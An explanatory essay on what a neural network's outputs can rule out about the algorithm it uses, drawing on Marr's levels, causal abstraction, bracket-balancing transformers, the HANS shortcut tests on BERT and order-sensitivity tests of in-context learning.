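# Inferring a Neural Network's Algorithm from Its Outputs: What Behaviour Can Rule Out Before Internal Analysis

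## What it takes to rule out an algorithm from outputs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training process adjusts the weights until the program does its task well, and nobody writes out the steps it follows. When a network learns to add numbers, or to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its developers can see that its answers are mostly right without knowing what procedure produces them.

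Researchers can investigate which algorithm a neural network uses in two ways. They can examine its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Or they can list some algorithms the network might be using, work out what each would output on a set of questions, and compare those outputs with the network's. If an algorithm's outputs differ from the network's, researchers can rule it out before they start the harder work of looking inside.

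Psychologists have long worked in the second way, because for most of their field's history they could not watch a mind at work. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) propose applying psychologists' methods to the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One reason they give is that many of the companies that build leading systems keep the weights private, so behaviour is often the only evidence outsiders have.

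### Functions and algorithms

A mathematical function pairs each input with an answer. Addition pairs 47 and 38 with 85. An algorithm is a series of steps that produces the answer, and many different algorithms can give the same answer for every input. To add 47 and 38, a schoolchild might add the right-hand column, get 15, write 5 and carry the 1 to the next column on the left, as with any column that sums to ten or more. Somebody else might start at 47 and count up 38 times, or recall the sum from a memorised table.

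The separation between what a system computes and how it computes it owes much of its influence to David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, put the nature of a computation and the algorithms that implement it on different, "nearly independent" levels of description. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, recall his example of an adding machine. We can know that the machine adds without knowing whether it uses Arabic, Roman or binary numerals, or what procedure it applies to them.

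A candidate algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, with named intermediate quantities, proposed as what the network computes. For addition, the column method has column sums and carries, counting up has a running total, and a memorised table has neither. Two candidates that give the same answer on every input are input-output equivalent, so we cannot tell them apart from their answers, however many questions we ask.

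### Causal abstraction

Looking inside the network might tell the candidate algorithms apart, but only with a standard for when a network "has" a carry or a running total. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) supply one in *Causal Abstraction*. They treat the candidate algorithm as a small causal model with a few variables, each computed from others by a rule. They treat the network as a second, much larger causal model, and match each of the algorithm's variables to a group of the network's activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the matched activations changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts.

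Their worked example is a task with four shapes in two pairs. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "false" if only one does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". The source input is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, and its first pair doesn't match. If we run the algorithm on the base input but overwrite its value for "first pair matches" with the value from the source, neither pair counts as matching, and the answer flips to "true".

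To test a network, the researcher makes the same swap with activations. She runs the network on the source input, copies the activations that supposedly hold "first pair matches", pastes them into a run on the base input, and checks whether the output flips. This is one kind of intervention, a deliberate change to a network's internal activations to see how it affects the output. The candidate algorithm's score is the proportion of swaps on which it and the network give the same answer.

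If the base and the source are the same input, the swap replaces the activations with themselves and nothing changes. As Geiger and colleagues point out, the score is then the rate at which the network's ordinary answers match the algorithm's. So comparing outputs is the part of the full test that needs no access to the network's internals.

Ordinary inputs are a small part of the possible tests. With four positions and three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, which cover all of the network's behaviour on the task. Swapping one variable requires a base input and a source input, which can be chosen in 81² = 6,561 ways. Setting both variables from two separate sources gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations. A lookup table of the 81 answers would get every input right, but it has no "first pair matches" variable to swap.

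Comparing outputs still makes sense as a first filter, since a candidate that gets the outputs wrong has failed the full test already. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, treat similar input-output behaviour as the minimum for any account of a network's workings, and then require each internal step to match as well. They don't ask for agreement on every input, which they think much too strong in practice. They ask for agreement with high probability on inputs from some chosen distribution. That is sensible, since real networks make stray mistakes, but it means a candidate can pass or fail depending on which inputs the researcher happened to choose. (Internal tests have ambiguities of their own: *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) finds one popular kind of internal evidence "too flexible to be helpful" even for a simple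 bracket language.)

### Four kinds of signature

A behavioural signature is a pattern in outputs that one candidate predicts and at least one rival does not. Researchers mostly use four kinds.

- Error patterns concern which wrong answers occur, and where, as distinct from how many. An adder that drops its carries will give 75 for 47 + 38, exactly ten too low.
- Altered tasks are unusual versions of familiar ones, such as addition in base 9. A procedure that carries at whatever number the base dictates should survive the change, and a memorised table of ordinary sums should not.
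- Difficulty scaling is the way accuracy or effort changes as the problem grows. A procedure with a small chance of a slip at each step should get steadily worse as the numbers get longer.
- Invariance tests check that outputs stay the same under a change the candidate ignores.

Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. A procedure that goes through the list adding one for each letter should not do so much worse on the shorter list. They explain that 30 appears more often than 29 in ordinary text, and that a network trained mainly to predict text does better when the right answer is a common one.

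### From mismatch to refutation

It is tempting to conclude that GPT-4 was not counting one letter at a time. That is probably right, but the inference has a gap in it. A candidate algorithm predicts nothing alone. To get from "the network counts one letter at a time" to "it will answer 29", we also need to assume that the network took in the list correctly, that it understood the question as a request to count, and that it reported the total it arrived at. These are auxiliary assumptions: anything besides the candidate that the prediction needs. Writing H for the candidate, A for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted output, the argument runs:

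(H and A) implies O. The network's output is not O. Therefore not (H and A).

We can conclude that at least one of H and A is false, but not which one. Ku and colleagues make a related point using the psychologist's distinction between competence (the underlying ability) and performance (the behaviour we observe). A model may have the ability but fail because of the wording of the question or the method of evaluation.

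Refutation is still possible. Researchers can often check an auxiliary assumption separately. If the network can repeat the list back without error, its wrong count is harder to blame on misreading. Researchers can also look for failures that a false auxiliary assumption would not explain. A general tendency to misread lists should reduce accuracy about as much on lists of 30 letters as on lists of 29, so it does not explain an accuracy gap of 80 percentage points between them well.

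A correct prediction supports a candidate algorithm less than a wrong one counts against it, because a correct prediction also supports every rival that predicts the same output. Elimination also works only on candidates that somebody has thought of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, in which totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. A person might do this with ordinary carries, but the network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect. Before then, someone could have ruled out every procedure on a sensible list without having listed the true one.

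### An example with brackets

Suppose a network reads a string of round brackets and answers whether it is balanced, meaning that every opening bracket has a closing partner later in the string and no closing brackets are left over. We consider three algorithms it might be using.

Candidate A tracks depth by adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. It answers "yes" if the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero, which gives the correct answer for every string. Candidate B only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Candidate C only checks that the string starts with "(" and ends with ")". B and C are heuristics, shortcut rules that give the right answer on common inputs and the wrong one on others.

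| String | A: depth | B: equal counts | C: first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | yes |
| `(()` | no | no | yes |
| `)(` | no | yes | no |
| `())(()` | no | yes | yes |

All the candidates give the same answer on `(())`, so it can't tell them apart. The other strings are diagnostic inputs, on which at least two candidates give different answers. A "no" on `())(()` is the most informative answer in the table because it counts against both heuristics. The depth on that string runs 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, so its only fault is the dip below zero at the third bracket.

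The last row also separates the depth tracker from a candidate that isn't in the table, a network that checks for equal counts and also checks the first and last brackets. They agree on the first three strings and differ only on the last, `())(()`. A researcher who stopped after three strings would have eliminated both heuristics in the table and might have concluded too early that the network tracks depth.

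A single "yes" on the unbalanced string `())(()` is weak evidence against depth tracking. The network might track depth but mix up the order of the two middle brackets. It would then in effect be reading `()()()`, which is balanced, so a depth tracker would answer "yes". If the network says "yes" to hundreds of such strings but handles equally long strings correctly elsewhere, it becomes hard to believe that misreading is the cause.

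Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ran this kind of experiment on 270 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained on a million bracket strings. Half the strings were balanced, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The depth rule and the equal-counts rule therefore agreed on every training string, and a network could get a perfect score with either. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind, which doesn't help decide between the two rules. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings like `)(` and `())(()`, which have equal counts but the brackets in the wrong order.

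Most of the networks now fell into separate groups, with one accepting nearly all of the strings, as the equal-counts rule predicts, and another mostly rejecting them, as the depth rule predicts. Networks with two or three layers could end up in either group, depending on training settings and the random seed, so the design and training data alone would not have been enough to tell which rule a network followed.

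A small, unexpected third group of networks answered "yes" if the first bracket was an opening one and "no" otherwise. This rule gets half of the unbalanced training strings wrong, so these networks cannot have been relying on it during training on those strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, the auxiliary assumption that a network uses one algorithm for all its inputs also fails. A researcher who saw only the new strings would have been wrong about the behaviour on the training strings. It helped a great deal that the researchers had built the task and knew the two main rules in advance, advantages that people studying a large language model seldom have.

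### Two algorithms that no string separates

*Patterning* (2026), which reuses 30 of these networks, describes the wrongly ordered strings as a measure of which algorithm a network has developed. Strictly speaking, they show which function it computes, because more than one algorithm can track depth.

One depth tracker reads from left to right and stores only the current depth, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. Another computes the depth at every position at once by counting the opening and closing brackets up to that point, without using the depth at any other position. It then checks that no depth is negative and that the last is zero.

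The second method suits a transformer fairly well. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reviews a construction by Yao and colleagues in which a single attention layer, a component that lets each position draw on the positions before it, counts the brackets. At position *t*, the layer averages all the brackets so far, with each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, so the result is the depth divided by *t*. On `())(()` this gives 1, 0, −1/3, 0, 1/5, 0. These values have the same signs as the depths, and the balance check needs only the signs.

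Both trackers accept exactly the strings whose depth never goes negative and ends at zero. They are input-output equivalent, so no number of test strings can distinguish them, but swapping internal values between runs can. For example, with `()))` as the base input (depths 1, 0, −1, −2) and `(())` as the source (depths 1, 2, 1, 0), we can replace the base input's depth after the second bracket with the source's, which is 2. The left-to-right tracker computes the next depths from that value, gets 1 and then 0, and outputs "yes". The all-at-once tracker computes its third and fourth depths directly from the string, so it still gets −1 and −2 and outputs "no".

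*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) does this kind of matching in detail for another bracket algorithm, which keeps a stack of the open brackets. The paper matches each step of the algorithm to the transformer components that carry it out, and gives a causal test of each match.

### Four views

How much can we learn, then, before opening the network? There are roughly four views.

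The most modest view is that outputs can rule out algorithms. A few well-chosen inputs are enough to rule out a candidate, or a whole family of candidates that share a property, and we needn't know what the network does instead. A more ambitious view is that outputs can identify the algorithm if one candidate reproduces the network's answers, including its mistakes, much more closely than its rivals do.

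Others think that outputs can't settle which algorithm a network uses. However well an algorithm matches the outputs, there are equivalent ones that match equally well, like the two depth trackers, and there are theorems about how much outputs leave undecided. This view conflicts with the claim that outputs can identify the algorithm, but it allows that they can rule out many candidates.

The fourth view is that failures show faulty execution, not a missing algorithm. A person who knows long multiplication will sometimes drop a digit, and we don't conclude that she used another method. This view does threaten our ability to rule out an algorithm, because it attributes a wrong answer to a failure of the auxiliary assumptions. Someone who holds it could see a network answer "yes" to `())(()` and still believe that it tracks depth.

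## The view that outputs can exclude an algorithm: shortcuts in sentence-inference models

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge" but not "The judge paid the actor". Between 2018 and 2020, researchers used this task to show, from the models' answers alone, that several highly rated models were not working out what the sentences meant. These studies are the strongest evidence that outputs can rule out an algorithm.

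### The MNLI dataset

Most of the experiments used MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). The premises came from ten kinds of English text, including government reports, fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. For each premise, a paid crowd worker wrote three hypotheses: one that had to be true given the premise (labelled "entailment"), one that had to be false ("contradiction"), and one that might be either ("neutral"). For example, the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" are labelled neutral.

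A model reads both sentences and picks a label. The three labels are about equally common, so a model that always picks the same label scores about 35%.

### Answering without the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, treating each one as a collection of words and word pairs. It still labelled about 54% of MNLI examples and 67% of SNLI examples correctly. SNLI is an older dataset that Stanford researchers made from image captions in much the same way as MNLI.

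In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) also tested a neural network that saw only the hypothesis, using ten inference datasets. It scored 55% on MNLI and 69% on SNLI, and on six of the ten datasets it clearly beat always giving the most common answer. On one of them it scored 87%, compared with 81% for the best published model that saw both sentences.

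The crowd workers introduced these clues. To write a false sentence, they often used a negation, so "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. For a true sentence, they often made the premise vaguer, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal". For a neutral one, they often added a reason or purpose. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this, since their sample answers included "There are animals outdoors" and some puppies running "to catch a stick".

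A model that scores 54% on MNLI may therefore be ignoring the premise. Higher scores are harder to interpret. Gururangan and colleagues split the test examples into those their classifier got right (easy) and those it got wrong (hard), then tested three stronger models on each part. The best model scored 77% overall, 88% on the easy part and 64% on the hard part. It can't be using the same rule as the classifier, which by definition scores zero on the hard part. But it might be using a more sophisticated rule that also ignores the premise, or using the premise for some pairs and the give-away words for others.

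The gap between the two parts doesn't prove that the model used give-away words either. The easy examples may also be easier for a model that reads both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that some of them contain real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal.

To exclude every algorithm that ignores the premise, we need sentence pairs that share a hypothesis but have different premises and different right answers. An algorithm that ignores the premise gives two such pairs the same answer, so it must get at least one wrong. An average score over a large test set does not exclude these algorithms, because few of its examples are diagnostic inputs.

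### How HANS was built

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, made a diagnostic test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They took three heuristics that a model might have learned from MNLI and, for each one, wrote sentence pairs on which it fails.

| Heuristic | Answers "entailment" when | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
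| Lexical overlap | all the hypothesis's words are in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

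The heuristics are nested. A constituent is always an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run always consists of words from the premise.

MNLI's training data gave good reason to suspect that models would learn these heuristics. In it, 2,158 pairs support the lexical-overlap heuristic and only 261 contradict it. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic. Even the contradicting pairs may do little to stop a model from learning a heuristic. In 133 of the 261 pairs that contradict lexical overlap, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with a separate rule about negation and use the overlap heuristic for everything else.

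For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They filled each template with different words to make 1,000 pairs, 30,000 in all. One template pairs "The lawyer by the actor ran" with the hypothesis "The actor ran", which does not follow.

They also checked some auxiliary assumptions. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense together, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd, such as a book reading a student. When a pair depended on what kind of object a verb takes, they used only verbs that appeared in each relevant construction at least 50 times in the MNLI training data. They kept the three sets separate, so no hypothesis in the lexical-overlap set is an unbroken run of words from its premise.

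### Accuracy on each heuristic

They tested four models, all trained on MNLI. Decomposable Attention matches words between the two sentences without information about word order. ESIM reads the words in sequence. SPINN combines words into phrases using a grammatical analysis of the sentence. BERT is a transformer that Google had already trained on a large amount of text before the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on MNLI.

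HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so they counted "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. The percentages below are accuracies, and random guessing would score 50% in each HANS column.

| Model | MNLI | Follows: overlap | Follows: subsequence | Follows: constituent | Doesn't follow: overlap | Doesn't follow: subsequence | Doesn't follow: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
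| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The models predicted "entailment" almost every time, so their accuracy was close to 100% when that was the right answer and far below chance when it wasn't.

HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. On a sample of the pairs, crowd workers averaged 76% (excluding those who failed simple control questions), and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair, getting 75% right when the hypothesis followed and 77% when it didn't. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain why the models' errors were nearly all of one kind.

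### What the results exclude

The results exclude any procedure that works out who did what to whom in these sentences and answers accordingly. For "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", such a procedure would answer "non-entailment", but BERT's accuracy on 1,000 pairs like this was 0%. Anyone who attributes this to faulty execution of the procedure has to explain why the faults almost always produced the same wrong answer. Random errors would also have lowered accuracy on pairs where the correct answer is "entailment".

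BERT's outputs also exclude the pure lexical-overlap rule. Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so the rule would label all 30,000 pairs "entailment". Decomposable Attention and ESIM come within a few percentage points of doing this, but BERT does not. BERT got 39% right on pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", where the first sentence does not entail the second and the rule would always be wrong. It got 77% right on pairs like "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" and "The secretaries saw the actors", where the rule would always be right.

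The results also show that neither the subsequence nor the constituent heuristic fully explains the first three models' behaviour. The hypotheses in the lexical-overlap set are not unbroken runs of words from the premise, so neither of these narrower heuristics would lead a model to answer "entailment" on them. Yet the three models gave that answer at least 94% of the time.

The results make it likely, but don't establish, that the models relied on lexical overlap. A model that answers "entailment" whenever two sentences are similar enough overall, or whenever the hypothesis mentions nothing new, would also answer "entailment" on nearly every pair in HANS, so the test can't distinguish these rules from the overlap rule. Accuracy on MNLI does rule out a model that always answers "entailment", since it would score only about a third. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* describes the models' behaviour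 as consistent with the heuristics. Similarly, *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), which uses HANS to test a Llama 2 model, treats a poor score as a sign that the model is "likely using these heuristics".

### One hundred copies of BERT

The table above shows one trained copy of each model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, asked whether another copy would behave the same way. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, with the same pretrained weights and the same data. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples.

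On new MNLI examples the copies performed almost identically, scoring between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies chose the same label 93% of the time on average. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 copies labelled 6,526 correctly and 526 incorrectly. In one of the 526, a man in the premise leaves one animal behind and borrows another, and the hypothesis swaps the animals' names. The researchers take errors like this as further evidence for the overlap heuristic, and this one comes from ordinary text rather than a template.

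The copies' accuracy on HANS varied widely. On the lexical-overlap pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, it ranged from 5% to 55%, with an average of 28%. On the subject-object swaps, it ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. The BERT in the original HANS study scored 0% on these swaps.

So we exclude an algorithm only for one trained network, as with the bracket networks of Li and colleagues. They made their training data ambiguous deliberately, whereas MNLI is ambiguous by accident.

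Some failures did recur in every copy. On passives, such as the pair "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", none of the 100 copies got more than 4% right, so it is reasonable to generalize this failure to BERT fine-tuned on MNLI.

The copies seem to differ in their weights as well as their answers. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies that do better on the overlap pairs and those that do worse lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. A basin is a region of possible weights where the network's training error is low. Even the best copy in the better group got 45% of the overlap pairs wrong.

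### Was the training data at fault?

A fair objection is that MNLI gave the models almost no evidence against the shortcut, since only 261 of its 392,702 training pairs contradict the overlap heuristic. On this account, the models learned a rule that fit their training data, and HANS reveals a problem with that data.

This doesn't undermine the exclusion, because whatever the cause, the trained network did not use word order in the way that correct inference requires. But it does limit what we can conclude about the network's abilities, since a model that does not use grammar after one kind of training might still be able to use it.

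Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, set out two explanations for BERT's failure. BERT might represent the grammar of a sentence but never have learned that it matters for this task, which they call a missed connection. Or its pretrained representations might lack the grammatical information it needs. If the first explanation is right, a few extra training examples of one construction should help on other constructions too. If the second is right, BERT will need many examples of each.

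Researchers can test this by adding examples to the training data (data augmentation). McCoy and colleagues had already tried it with 30,000 extra pairs modelled on HANS. BERT and ESIM then got nearly all of HANS right. Decomposable Attention still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, as we would expect from a model with no information about word order.

BERT might have just learned the templates, so the experiment was repeated with some templates left out of training. BERT got 100% on subject-object swaps it hadn't trained on. But when the only passives in the extra training data were ones where the hypothesis didn't follow, it got 0% on passives where the hypothesis did follow, and vice versa. It may have learned to give every passive the answer it had seen for passives in training, which would be another shortcut.

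Min and colleagues used far fewer examples and only one construction. They swapped the subject and object of sentences from MNLI, pairing "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the non-entailed hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Adding about 400 of these examples, roughly 0.1% of the training set, raised accuracy on HANS's subject-object swaps from 19% to 100%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The table gives average accuracy on pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow, before and after training with the largest set of 1,215 examples. Its second column shows whether the hypothesis keeps its words in the same order as the premise.

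| Type of pair | Same word order as premise? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | no | 19% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | no | 41% | 89% |
| Relative clause | no | 33% | 83% |
| Conjunction | no | 45% | 81% |
| Passive | yes | 1% | 13% |
| All subsequence pairs | yes | 5% | 23% |
| All constituent pairs | yes | 13% | 18% |

BERT improved on relative clauses and conjunctions without seeing any new examples of them. Min and colleagues take this as support for a missed connection, but they think BERT may lack the grammatical information for passives.

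The second column suggests that BERT may instead have learned to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis keeps the premise's word order, and to do so less readily when it doesn't. All the constructions with large gains break the order, while passives whose hypothesis doesn't follow keep it. This would still be a shortcut, though a better one than plain overlap. It would also explain why BERT's accuracy fell from 100% to 67% on passives whose hypothesis does follow, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", since these break the order. Averaged over both kinds of passive, accuracy fell from about 50% to 40%, which is worse than guessing.

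A strict word-order rule doesn't fit, however, because it would have rejected all of those passives, and BERT still accepted two-thirds of them. BERT also improved from 2% to 50% on pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where the second sentence keeps the word order of the first. The new training probably taught it some grammar and some word-order matching, but we can't tell from these scores how much of each.

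We can be more confident that BERT's failure on subject-object swaps did not come from an inability to tell the two sentences apart, because a few hundred examples would hardly have been enough to teach it from scratch what subjects and objects are.

### Later language models

The models in these studies are now old, but BERT trained in the same way still gives much the same results. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinary fine-tuned BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs. The paper's method for finding and reducing shortcuts raised the HANS score to 54%, but the score varied widely across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

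Newer language models can pick up the same bias from MNLI. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models from Meta's Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family on a small part of MNLI, then tested them on HANS for the old heuristics. Training with plain-language guidance about the task as a learning signal raised HANS accuracy for both families. Most of the gain came on pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, which suggests that without the method the models answered "entailment" too often.

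In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Google's small Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% on HANS, little better than chance. When the researchers amplified some of the internal components that help it process grammatical dependencies, its score rose to 54.9%. A model could score near 50% by always answering "entailment" or by guessing, so without a breakdown by correct label, the overall score doesn't show which shortcut Gemma used, if any.

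We can infer little from these results about the strongest systems of 2026. Testing those systems on HANS is also problematic because the dataset has been public since 2019, so training data drawn from recent web text may include its sentences and answers.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested larger models differently, by deleting all the nouns from inference examples. GPT-4o scored 81.5% on the original MNLI pairs. Without nouns, it kept 56% of its margin above chance, after a correction for its tendency to favour one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% and Mistral Large 3 kept 36%. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, kept 72%.

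The result builds on the 2018 experiments and has the same limitation. It shows that the words left after the deletion are enough to answer many of the questions, but GPT-4o may not rely on those words when it can also see the nouns. The result also depends heavily on the dataset. On ANLI, which was designed to be difficult for models, GPT-4o kept only 26% of its margin.

*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) studied a related shortcut, answering from memory instead of from the text. The researchers gave commercial language models short passages about well-known people. When a passage contradicted what a model had learned about the person, the model generally followed the passage. When the passage didn't contain the answer, models often gave one from memory. Someone who tested only the contradictory passages would have concluded that the models answered from the text.

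Other evidence is correlational. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models do better on inferences involving metaphors when the two sentences share more words and are shorter. An overlap heuristic would produce this pattern, but such sentences may also be easier to understand. HANS avoids this problem by including pairs on which the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

Give-away words haven't disappeared from the datasets either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers which see only the hypothesis also do well on inference examples written by language models. Some dataset makers now test their own data for such shortcuts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports results for a rule that chooses a label from the amount of word overlap. The rule's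 F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 57% on the unfiltered examples and 40% on the hard set kept after filtering.

For some recent models, behavioural tests rule out a shortcut rather than correct inference. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 language models on syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. Believable conclusions don't always follow from the premises, so judging by logic and judging by plausibility often give different answers. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with the logically correct answer 99.5% of the time and with the believable one only 51.6% of the time. A model that judged arguments by the plausibility of their conclusions would have shown the opposite pattern. Five of the other models scored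 below 70% on validity, and the study suggests that weaker models may depend more on plausibility.

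## Excluding a whole class of algorithms by a property its members share

HANS rules out candidate algorithms a few at a time, and there are always more candidates. Sometimes one test can rule out a whole class. For example, the sentence pairs that share a hypothesis but have different premises can rule out every algorithm that ignores the premise, including ones nobody has thought of.

Ruling out a class of algorithms this way requires proving that every algorithm in the class has some property and showing by measurement that the network's outputs lack it. The property is usually an invariance, so the measurement is usually an invariance test.

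### Gradient descent and the order of the examples

In-context learning is when a model uses examples in its prompt to do a new task, without any change to its weights. Given eight news articles, each followed by its topic, and then a ninth article, a language model will often name the ninth topic correctly. Because its weights stay fixed, it must extract the pattern from the eight examples while processing the prompt.

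One popular candidate is gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks. It measures a model's error on some examples (the loss), calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Dai and colleagues claimed in 2023 that in-context learning amounts to gradient descent, so that reading eight examples affects the model's next answer as if it had briefly trained on them. Other researchers constructed weights that make a transformer run gradient descent on a small linear model inside it.

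For a batch of N examples, one step of gradient descent is

new weights = old weights − η × (1/N) × (gradient on example 1 + … + gradient on example N),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so neither do the new weights.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, turned this into a test. They count an algorithm as equivalent to in-context learning if training on the examples and then asking the question always gives the same output as asking the question with the examples in the prompt. If the outputs match under two different orders of the examples, switching between those orders must change both outputs by the same amount. Reordering the examples doesn't change the output of batch gradient descent, so it can't change the output of an equivalent in-context learner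 either.

The order argument also applies to gradient descent on a hidden sub-model. Nobody knows which of a language model's weights would make up such a sub-model, and trying every subset is computationally infeasible. But the argument doesn't require finding them, because a batch update doesn't depend on the order of the examples, whichever weights it changes.

To measure order sensitivity, Shen and colleagues gave Meta's LLaMa-7B eight examples from AGNews, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic. They presented the examples in 10 of the 40,320 possible orders, chosen at random. For each order, they recorded the probability that the model gave to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. They took the standard deviation of each token's probability across the 10 orders and combined these over the vocabulary. If order made no difference, the result would be zero.

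They also fine-tuned the same model on the same examples for up to 200 passes, at four learning rates, and computed the same measure. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than any of the fine-tuning methods. The sensitivity of the fine-tuning methods shrank as training went on. The same gap appeared in two other language models, Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

The fine-tuning methods included two variants of gradient descent whose results depend on the order of the examples. Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights after each example or small group of examples. Adam also uses past gradients to adjust the size of each weight's step. One of the constructions that inspired the hypothesis processes its examples one by one, so a test of batch gradient descent alone would not have covered it.

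A model with one weight *w*, which always answers *w*, shows the difference. We start at *w* = 0 and train on two examples whose correct answers are 1 and 3, using a learning rate of 0.5 and a loss of half the squared error.

- A batch step moves *w* to 1, whatever the order.
- Single steps move *w* to 0.5 and then 1.75 if the 1 comes first.
- Single steps move *w* to 1.5 and then 1.25 if the 3 comes first.

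With a learning rate of 1, taking one step per example would leave *w* equal to the last answer, so stochastic gradient descent can be extremely sensitive to order if its steps are large enough. Shen and colleagues' comparison with stochastic gradient descent and Adam is experimental evidence about the settings they tried. Their proof covers only algorithms that ignore order, a large class that includes fitting a line by least squares and choosing the most common label among the examples.

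Shen and colleagues also argue from the transformer's design that a different order should change a language model's behaviour, because the model reads from left to right. The measurement rules out the class, but this argument alone isn't quite enough, because a model can read in order and still compute a result that ignores order. For example, the attention layer that averages brackets gets the same final value from `(())` as from `()()`.

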